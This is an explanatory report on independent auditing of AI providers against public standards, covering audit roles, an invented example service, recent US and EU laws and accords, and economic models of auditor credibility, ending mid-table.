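# Independent Auditing of AI Providers Against Public Standards, and Whether It Builds Public Trust

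## Who writes the standard, who checks it and who approves the service

An independent auditor checks whether an AI provider, meaning a company that develops or offers an AI service, meets written requirements, and reports the result. If a public body wrote the requirements, that body is the standard-setter. An approving body then uses the auditor's report to decide whether to allow the service onto the market, into a government contract or onto a list of approved products. Financial auditors and food inspectors have long done comparable work, but in AI the practice is new, and people still disagree about who should do which part of it.

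*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the information that bears on an AI system's safety is confidential, often for good reason, and takes an expert to interpret. Users cannot inspect it, and they have little reason to accept a company's assessment of itself. An outside auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion without disclosing the material.

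Schemes for checking AI systems have multiplied. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, covers calls from industry, federal proposals and recent state laws (Illinois now has an audit law for large AI developers). Some schemes would require audits of particular uses of AI. Others would license a market of private verifiers, set up a single testing body, or have a government office approve systems before release. The group warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

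### Four jobs and one invented service

Any approval scheme needs someone to write the standard, check providers against it, decide on approval, and oversee the checkers. Suppose a company named Orrery runs a chat service called Lantern. Both are invented, as are the other organisations and the figures that follow.

A public standards agency writes two requirements for chat services. In at least 98 per cent of test conversations where a user expresses an intention to die by suicide, the service must give the contact details of a crisis line. The provider must also repeat that test before every change of the underlying model and keep a record. The agency publishes both requirements before anyone checks compliance. *Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for this kind of work, also puts the requirements before the audit, because otherwise the auditor would not know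 what information to collect.

Orrery hires an audit firm, Calder. Calder's staff hold 1,000 test conversations with Lantern, which gives the crisis line in 984 of them. They also read a year of release records and interview the engineers who signed them. They find that Orrery changed the model nine times but ran the test only eight times. Calder reports that Lantern meets the first requirement and that Orrery fails the second.

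The report goes to a government approvals office. Its officials first check whether Calder's evidence is good enough, including whether the conversations were varied and whether Calder tested the version that customers use. They consider whether Lantern passes only after that. ISO/IEC likewise separate the review of the evidence, the decision and the formal statement. The office refuses approval. Orrery then installs a block that stops any release without a test record. Calder returns to check that the block works, and the office puts Lantern on its public list, with the version, the date and the requirements that the approval covers. If a later model does worse, the office can suspend or withdraw the entry.

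An accreditation body assessed Calder's competence before the firm took its first client, and it reviews a sample of Calder's files every year. If Calder has passed services it should have failed, the body can withdraw the firm's accreditation, and the approvals office will then stop accepting Calder's reports.

An auditor may have to write part of the standard it checks against. Lantern's result of 984 in 1,000, or 98.4 per cent, is above the 98 per cent threshold, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 97.4 to 99.0 per cent. Lantern passes if the agency meant the observed rate, but fails if the agency wanted 95 per cent confidence that the true rate exceeds 98 per cent. If the agency specified neither, Calder has to choose which test to apply.

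One organisation can also do several of these jobs. ISO/IEC allow the owner of a scheme to be a checking body itself, and certification firms commonly both carry out the audit and issue the certificate. By contrast, ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not certify anyone, so a company that wants a certificate has to find an outside certification body.

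### Audits, evaluations, certificates and accreditation

An audit is the whole process of gathering information about a product or organisation and judging objectively how far it meets stated requirements. Calder's entire engagement was an audit. An evaluation is a test of what a model does or can do, such as the 1,000 conversations, and it supplies one kind of evidence for an audit. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly in their 2026 paper, for any measurement or analysis of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The narrower sense is useful because it shows what testing a model leaves out. Calder learned from the records that the ninth test was missing, which no number of conversations with Lantern would have revealed.

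Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, service or organisation meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC add that this statement does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee. Accreditation is a formal third-party statement that an auditor is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. A visitor who sees an "accredited" badge on Calder's website therefore learns nothing about Lantern from it.

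The same vocabulary classifies checks by who performs them. A check is first-party if Orrery tests Lantern itself or uses a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. A hospital that tests Lantern before buying it carries out a second-party check, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third-party check comes from an organisation that is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

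Sources differ on where regulators belong in this scheme. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they represent users. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) counts an audit of a medical AI tool by the US Food and Drug Administration as third-party. It also notes that some people would apply the label to any contractor a company hires to audit it. The label "third-party" on a certificate therefore doesn't show who chose or paid the auditor.

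### A public standard or the company's own

Auditors can also check a provider against its own safety framework instead of a public standard. A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published such a framework by May 2025. Two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks.

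Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review establishes whether the company keeps the commitments in its framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, would keep the risks down. For compliance, the reviewer can work from the framework as written, break it into individual controls and check each one, or break it into processes and grade how mature each one is. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" to "audit" because "audit" usually implies a legal obligation, a more formal procedure and a higher level of assurance.

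Compliance reviews are valuable because outsiders, many employees and the board often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework. But their value depends on what the company promised. Suppose Orrery's framework required only that a senior employee "consider" self-harm risks before each release. Calder could confirm compliance in an afternoon, and a reader who took the result as a finding about Lantern's safety would be misled. Brundage and colleagues made the same point in 2026 with the claim "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could verify without achieving much. They want auditors to check a company against laws and industry best practice as well as its own claims.

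A provider that sets its own standard can lower it, and if two providers pass audits against different standards, the results don't show which is safer. A public standard solves both problems if the public body can write a good one and keep it current.

### The early proposals, 2020 to 2022

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) was one of the first proposals to divide these roles in AI. It argued that governments make rules far more slowly than AI develops and have little money to spend on doing it better, while self-regulation is quicker but leaves decisions to companies that nobody elected. Under the proposal, the government, rather than the regulated companies, would set the required outcomes, such as an acceptable level of safety. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from private regulators, which would compete for their business under government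 oversight. The paper took the risk of capture and collusion seriously, and discussed the credit rating agencies of 2008 and the Boeing 737 MAX as cases that show the limits of mixed public and private oversight.

In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and a large group of colleagues published a broader programme, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They wrote that AI companies had published many ethics principles that outsiders could not check. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can show to be more or less likely. The first of their ten recommendations was a task force on how to conduct and pay for third-party audits. The audits could be done by a body with government-backed powers, by several government agencies, by private experts, or internally with published results. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argued that private auditing should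 complement government regulation, not replace it. Clark and Hadfield were among the co-authors, and several lead authors worked at OpenAI, so the idea came partly from inside a company that such auditors would examine.

In 2022, Raji and colleagues asked what had made audits work or fail in other fields. They compared 13 existing schemes, from organic food labels to nursing-home inspections, on how each selects and scopes its audits, how independent its auditors are, what access they get, what professional rules bind them and what happens after an audit. Their design for AI has accreditation, a register of audit results, and an oversight board that sets rules for auditors and can discipline them. They doubted that audits would hold anyone to account without these measures.

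By 2026 Fathom, a US non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, was promoting this division of labour. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which builder, tester and standard-setter are "three separate entities, rather than one". Providers would opt in, and those that passed would gain a trusted signal and legal clarity.

| Proposal | Who writes the requirements | Who checks providers | Who oversees the checkers |
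|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hadfield, 2020 | Government sets outcomes; private regulators work out the rest | Private regulators | Government |
| Raji and colleagues, 2022 | Existing law is a starting point; an oversight board sets standards for audit work | A wide range of accredited outsiders | The oversight board |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | Government sets baseline standards; auditors also use company policies and best practice | Private auditors | Government, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" |
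| Fathom, 2026 | Government sets outcome-based standards | Licensed expert organisations | Whoever grants the licences |

These roles are often only partly separated. Clark and Hadfield's private regulators would design the detailed oversight as well as apply it, and some versions of the licensed-verifier model also leave the technical criteria to the verifiers. Both give the checker the kind of choice Calder had about the 98 per cent threshold, but on a much larger scale.

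### Separation and independence

Separation means that the standard-setter and the auditor are different organisations. Independence means that the auditor is free from financial, commercial or political pressure over its findings, including pressure through contracts or careers. A scheme can have either without the other.

In Lantern's scheme, the agency wrote the requirements and a separate firm, Calder, checked compliance. But Orrery chose Calder, pays it, and can switch to a more lenient firm next year. Raji and colleagues write that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the company also sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and the findings have few consequences. They give the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates and commissioned an audit from an outside consultancy. HireVue controlled the audit's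 scope, handled public communication of the results and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report.

Now suppose that one public agency writes the requirements, tests Lantern at public expense and decides on approval. This scheme doesn't separate the three roles, but Orrery neither chooses nor pays the people who test its product. However, the agency may be slow to admit that its own standard is poor, and a minister may put pressure on it. Brundage and colleagues give similar reasons in their 2026 paper for keeping most auditing in private hands, which they say spreads power over several institutions and makes politically motivated investigations less likely. To address the commercial pressure on private auditors, they propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and provider, and new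 ways of paying for audits. These measures all concern independence, and a scheme could adopt them without changing who writes the standard.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a provider or service, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. Brundage and colleagues tied the two closely together in 2020 by using "trust" to mean confidence gained from evidence about another party's claims. They wrote that people trust aircraft makers because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around airline safety, not because of publicity campaigns. This describes how trust ought to arise, but in everyday life people also trust a provider or service because of a logo.

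An auditing scheme can raise trust in a company without making the company more trustworthy. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a test method that it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues observe that this claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected its face images. A buyer could still have trusted the whole company because of one test. Brundage and colleagues (2026) describe a persistent version of this problem in financial auditing, an "expectations gap" in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors have a more limited mandate.

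Trust can also stay flat or fall while a service improves. Calder made Lantern safer when it found the missing test, but most users will never read the report, and some who do will remember only that Orrery skipped a safety check.

### The two questions for the evidence

Using a separate auditor might improve approval in two ways. It could make findings more accurate, so that auditors pass fewer bad services and fail fewer good ones, and it could lead the public to trust approved services more. Either effect could occur without the other, and each requires different evidence.

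Measuring accuracy requires some way of knowing the right answer, such as a second inspection that the first auditor did not expect. Measuring trust requires people to judge the same service under different arrangements. Both comparisons must change who writes the standard and keep everything else the same. An experiment that changes who pays the auditor measures independence, and applying its result to the separation of roles takes a further argument. A survey in which people prefer outside experts to company staff compares third-party with first-party checks, but does not show whether those people care who wrote the rules.

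## How current laws and agreements divide the roles

In the Lantern example, a public agency wrote the requirements, a separate firm checked them, and a government office decided whether to grant approval. Recent AI laws and agreements rarely separate these roles as clearly. Most let the provider write part of the standard, and several require no outside check.

Legal texts are good evidence of who has to do which job, but weak evidence of how well anyone does it. Much of the auditing they call for hasn't happened yet. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, and the companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have until the end of December to hire an auditor.

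### Illinois requires an audit, but developers write much of the standard

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the yearly audit a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

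The act regulates the auditor as well as the developer. The auditor must be competent, cannot hold financial interests in the developer, and gets access to unredacted material, including trade secrets and security details that the developer can leave out of its public documents. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also mentions rules on reporting, keeping and publishing the audit results.

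These rules remove some threats to independence but not others. An auditor with no shares in Orrery, the invented company behind Lantern, does not profit when Orrery's value rises. But under the act the developer hires the auditor, so the commercial pressure that Calder faced would remain.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act. Much of the act concerns a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which each large developer must write, follow, publish and update every year. The state chose the subjects the framework must cover, but the developer decides what to promise under each. According to LegiScan, the subjects are how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity, its internal governance, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks from using its own models in-house.

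California signed SB 53 into law in September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed its definitions, thresholds and structure. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but lets the developer choose them. The developer must also describe how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice into its framework. A public standard therefore becomes part of the developer's commitments only if the developer adopts it.

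Suppose Orrery's framework forbids the release of any model that answers more than 40 per cent of a set of hard questions about making pathogens. An auditor could confirm that Orrery ran the test, that the model scored 31 per cent, and that nobody altered the questions to lower the score. Even if the auditor thought any score above 20 per cent was unsafe, it would have no obvious ground to find Orrery non-compliant. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this is a compliance review, which leaves it mostly to the developer to judge whether the framework is adequate.

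Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Illinois has no approving body either, so a developer can release a model without a favourable audit. The audit could still matter a good deal, because a published finding that a company broke its own safety rules would interest customers, insurers and courts. Nobody will know how much it matters until the first reports appear.

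### California and New York rely on disclosure

Unlike Illinois, neither California nor New York requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the difference as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

California's law, in force since January 2026, puts some pressure on what developers write. A large developer must follow its published framework, report serious incidents to the state, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. But the state can act only once it learns of a false statement, and without an auditor it depends on incidents, whistleblowers and its own enquiries. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027,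 has a similar design. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how officials carry out the Californian law could matter well beyond the state. Two other states have already used the law as a template.

Of the three similar state laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. Comparing the states would still be a poor test of what audits achieve, because the same few companies fall under all three laws. If an Illinois auditor makes a developer fix its release procedure, Californians and New Yorkers benefit too, and the comparison would show no effect. Even a clean comparison would measure only the value of having an outside audit, not whether it matters who wrote the standard.

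### The White House accord leaves the auditor undefined

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord covers present systems too. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

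The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in order:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they are meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
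- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

The external auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. The four layers set no minimum for how well a control must work. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. So under the accord, the audited companies write the standard, jointly or alone, and the auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's board. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

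The September text had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that on 3 December the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies through its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. SpaceX appears in the December list in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a board committee meeting. The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no date for finishing an audit.

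Under these dates, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the internal standards that the auditor will check. The auditor could use the time to study the company's systems, but the company might also ask it to help draft the standards, in which case the auditor would be checking its own work a few months later.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about a similar case, in which a firm reviews controls it helped a company design. Desai also objects more broadly that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different rigour. A narrow audit could also mislead customers about the rest of the system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of the auditors' quality.

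Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business. They would probably also bring business to the working auditor behind Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut as well as protecting the public. But the accord's wording, which anyone can check, supports the objection. The accord uses the word "independent" and leaves each company to decide what it means.

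Eleven days before the signing, the AI Evaluator Forum had published a definition in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter called for outside evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It said that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. It also called for companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. It did not call for companies to stop paying evaluators.

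In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise in frontier models, should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It has begun to give a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

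The same firm could meet one set of conditions and fail the other. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture is so large that it may not depend on that business, so it could meet Anthropic's test. Whether it meets the Forum's test depends on how "significant" the business is, and the accord doesn't give anyone outside the company the job of deciding that.

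### The EU requires outside certificates for a few systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to the Lantern scheme, but only for some products. It treats high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, differently from general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. The European Commission asked two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, so a "public" standard in the EU can be drafted by a private committee. The associations' members are national standards bodies, and experts from companies can join the drafting committees. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows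 the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If suitable standards are not produced, the Commission can write common specifications itself.

The independent auditor here is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority designates and monitors. It must be independent of the provider and must not have helped design the AI system. In the procedure for biometric systems, it can examine the technical documentation, the training and test data and, as a last resort, the trained model and its parameters. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, so it also does part of the approving body's job.

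Most high-risk systems do not go through a notified body. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including employment, education and access to essential services, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration. In the eighth, biometrics (which includes facial recognition), the provider may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise, including when no suitable standards exist, it needs outside assessment. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

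Outside checking under the Act therefore partly substitutes for a finished standard. In biometrics, a provider that follows a complete standard can do without an outside auditor. If an audit is required because no standard exists, the auditor has to judge the system against broad legal language, and so has much more discretion than Calder had over the 98 per cent threshold.

The standards were late, which delayed the rules. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It will therefore be some time before the EU scheme produces a record of certified high-risk systems.

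Providers of general-purpose models are on a separate timetable, with duties that began in August 2025 and that the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate the models and reduce the risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted under the Commission's AI Office and published in July 2025. Under the code, each provider writes its own safety and security framework, including the criteria for when a risk is acceptable.

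The code also asks signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. A provider can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search, such as a public call, finds no one suitable. The provider includes the evaluators' reports in its own report to the AI Office or explains why there are none. The code does not ask the evaluators to audit whether the provider followed its own framework. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring the largest online platforms to commission a yearly outside audit of their compliance.

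The AI Office does much of the checking. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same institution oversees the drafting of the code, judges whether providers comply and punishes those that don't.

### Government bodies that write the rules and run the tests

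The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation combines standard-setting and testing more openly. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It develops guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and it tests models, often under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged them less capable and less secure than American models.

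Because the Center's staff both test models and write the guidance, they learn quickly which measurements fail and can change the guidance without waiting for another organisation to agree. Developers also cannot threaten to take their business to a more lenient tester. But the Center faces a different pressure, because when the Commerce Department renamed it, the department also gave it the task of representing American interests against burdensome foreign regulation of US technology. A reader in another country could reasonably want a second opinion on the Center's DeepSeek findings, although this task does not make them wrong.

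The White House has combined the roles more closely in its own review of new models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework that gives the government up to 30 days to examine a frontier model before release (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). In August, officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocates asked for its release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

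Observers disagree about how voluntary the review is. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement functionally equivalent to a licensing regime. It argues that the president now determines the standards, who gets early access and when a company may release a model, all without explicit authority from Congress. If this is right, one part of government does three of the four jobs in the Lantern scheme. The review is closer to a consultation if companies really can decline it, though few would want to refuse the White House.

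Keeping the standard secret is a separate problem from having one agency both write the standard and test against it. If that agency publishes the standard and the results, outsiders can dispute either. When the standard is secret, they cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test was easy. A separate auditor would not solve this if it also had to keep the standard secret.

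### Proposals for a federal scheme

Congress is considering several proposals, including a draft called the Great American AI Act, which has a part on independent verification. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 2026, would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI, and its full name includes the words "Independent Evaluation". A federal law could add to the Illinois audit duty or displace it, since Congress can override state law in matters of interstate commerce.

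Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. Developers know more than legislators about how frontier models fail, and a body of their own could revise a standard in weeks. But developers would also have a say in how hard the standard is to pass. The six signatories of the White House accord have already agreed to meet and update their standards together, which is a looser version of the same arrangement. A more formal body could be an improvement if outsiders had votes and it published its decisions.

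The table sets out who does each job. "Nobody" under approval means that a provider can release its model without anyone's prior consent.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Who approves | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | State sets duties; developer writes its framework | Independent auditor | Developer | Nobody | Attorney General enforces the developer's duties |
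| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | State sets duties; developer writes its framework | No outside audit required | No one | Nobody | State authorities |
| White House accord | The companies, alone and jointly | Internal team and an external auditor or evaluator | Company | Nobody | Committee of the company's board |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Provider or notified body | Provider | Notified body, where the provider uses one | National authorities |
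| EU AI Act, the seven other listed areas | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Provider | Provider | Provider signs its own declaration | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | EU law and an expert-drafted code; provider writes its framework | Provider and external evaluators; the AI Office can test too | Provider, except for the AI Office's own tests | Nobody | AI Office |
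| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Center writes voluntary guidance | The Center | Federal government | Nobody | Commerce Department |
| White House pre-release review | Federal government, unpublished | Federal government | Not public | Formally nobody; critics say the White House | Not public |

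## Theory: when a separate auditor makes an approval more credible

Illinois, the White House accord and parts of the EU's AI Act all call for an outside auditor, usually one that the provider hires. Economists and political scientists have long studied when such an auditor's verdict should be believed. Their models cannot predict how AI auditors will behave, but they show which conditions must hold for a pass to be credible. Several of those conditions have little to do with who wrote the standard.

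### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 70 per cent of AI providers comply with a standard. An auditor passes 95 per cent of the compliant providers and, by mistake or otherwise, 20 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 providers, 665 compliant and 60 non-compliant ones pass, so about 92 per cent of the 725 that pass comply. An approvals office that was 70 per cent confident in a provider before the audit can be about 92 per cent confident after a pass.

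A more lenient auditor passes 98 per cent of compliant providers and 80 per cent of the rest. It wrongly fails fewer compliant providers than the strict auditor does, but 926 providers pass and only 74 per cent of them comply, so a pass raises confidence that a provider complies by just four percentage points. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the ratio of the two pass rates determines how far a pass shifts the odds of compliance. The ratio is 4.75 for the strict auditor and about 1.2 for the lenient one. The few fails the lenient auditor gives still deserve attention, since 60 of the 74 providers it fails are non-compliant.

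If half the auditors are strict and half lenient, and nobody can tell which is which, a pass supports only 82 per cent confidence. The strict auditors lose credibility because of the lenient ones. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among AI providers as a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad and so discount every seller's claims. The paper proposes independent certification as the remedy, but this would help only if buyers could tell good certifiers from bad ones.

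These percentages measure confidence that a service complies with the standard, not that it is safe. Suppose 80 per cent of compliant services are safe, compared with 40 per cent of non-compliant ones. The strict auditor's pass then raises confidence that a service is safe from 68 to 77 per cent. Even an auditor who never made a mistake could raise it only to 80 per cent, and raising it further would require a better standard.

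### Arguments for separating the roles

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, in *Enriching the RIT framework*, treat regulation as a relationship among three parties: a regulator that makes rules, a target that must follow them, and an intermediary between the two, such as an auditor. Regulators use intermediaries because they offer staff, expertise, access to the target or a reputation for neutrality. But intermediaries have goals of their own, so Abbott and colleagues stress that it matters who selects them and how.

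An agency that writes a standard and also inspects against it has a reason to overlook the standard's failures. Suppose Lantern gives the crisis line in 98.4 per cent of test conversations, as the agency requires, but then carries on chatting as before. To report the problem, an agency inspector would have to criticise a rule written by colleagues, a conflict that Calder doesn't have. The strongest objection is that Calder has its own reason to keep quiet, because it sells audits against this standard and a new one would make its checklists obsolete. Inspection firms also tend to press for rules that they can check from documents, which costs them less than fieldwork. A government could also get an outside opinion of its rules without separating the two roles, for example by asking its national audit office to review them.

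A provider may also find it harder to collude with two bodies than with one. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, model regulators who may collude with the firm they oversee. Splitting the monitoring among several regulators leaves each with less discretion, and competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent. This result depends on the assumption that the firm would accept the secret deals regulators offer whatever its characteristics. However, Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that two regulators produce a less efficient outcome than one in a single round of regulation, and argues that governments still use several because their ability to commit to a policy is limited.

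Laffont and Martimort split the monitoring of a firm, which is different from separating rule-writing from checking. Suppose Orrery has a 20 per cent chance of winning over any one body, independently of the others. If two auditors test Lantern and both must pass it, Orrery has to win over both, and its chance falls to 4 per cent. But if one body writes the standard and another audits Lantern against it, Orrery needs to win over only one of them, since either a lax standard or a lax audit would let Lantern pass. Orrery's chance then rises to 36 per cent. Separating these two roles therefore protects against capture only if each body checks the other's work. For instance, auditors could publish the weaknesses they find in the standard, and the standard-setter could re-test services that auditors have passed.

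The third argument is about capacity. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that society does not depend entirely on governments for expertise, staff and the ability to change quickly. A private firm can raise salaries or open an office without waiting for a budget vote. But qualified people are scarce whoever employs them, and Brundage and colleagues list growing quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. A government can also hire private laboratories and still decide which one tests which provider. The records of industries that have used both public and private auditors are a better guide on this point than theory.

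### Arguments against

When one body writes the standard and another audits against it, each can blame the other after a failure. If a Lantern user comes to harm after the service gave the crisis line number and changed the subject, the agency can argue that an expert auditor should have noticed the problem, and Calder can answer that the standard required only the number. A single agency doing both jobs would have nobody else to blame. But a written division of work can also make responsibility easier to trace, because an investigator can compare the tests the published standard required with the tests recorded in Calder's files. This works only if the standard is specific and the investigator has access to the files.

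Separating the auditor from the standard-setter can also delay improvements to the standard. A combined body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can build what it learns from testing into its guidance at once. Calder's testers might find within a week that people hint at suicide far more often than they state it, so the agency's requirement misses most of the relevant conversations. That finding might stay in a confidential report until the next public consultation. A scheme can shorten the delay by requiring auditors to report defects in the standard directly to the standard-setter. An auditor with many clients may spot patterns that a small agency would miss, although it can slant its advice to suit its own business.

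Vague standards are the most serious problem, because they undo the separation. Calder already had some discretion over the 98 per cent threshold, and a duty to respond "appropriately" to users in distress would let it decide nearly everything. With several auditors in the market, Orrery could pick the one that interpreted the standard most generously. The standard-setter can limit this by answering auditors' questions with published rulings that bind all of them. Broad standards have some advantage, since a precise rule about typed conversations may be useless a year later when most people talk to Lantern aloud. But they also give discretion to an auditor the provider can replace, which is risky.

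### When a false pass pays

An auditor who passes a service it should fail keeps the client but risks exposure. A false pass pays when

profit kept > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose Calder expects $600,000 in profit from Orrery's account over the next few years and would lose the account if it failed Lantern. If someone exposed a false pass, fines and lost clients would cost Calder $5 million. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the expected penalty is $250,000, so a false pass is worth $350,000 to Calder. A false pass loses money on average once the chance of exposure rises above 12 per cent.

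Three changes to the scheme would affect this calculation. If a public body assigned auditors at random, Calder's verdict would no longer decide whether it kept the work, and it would gain nothing by passing Lantern. With pooled fees, providers would pay into a common fund that paid auditors a set rate, so Orrery could not withhold payment or pay extra for a friendly report. But if Orrery still chose its auditor, Calder would still lose the account by failing Lantern. Re-checks would raise the chance of catching a false pass. In the table, a second team repeats one audit in five without warning and catches a false pass four times out of five.

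| Arrangement | Profit kept by passing | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Net gain from a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrery chooses and pays | $600,000 | 5% | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Pooled fees, Orrery still chooses | $600,000 | 5% | $250,000 | $350,000 |
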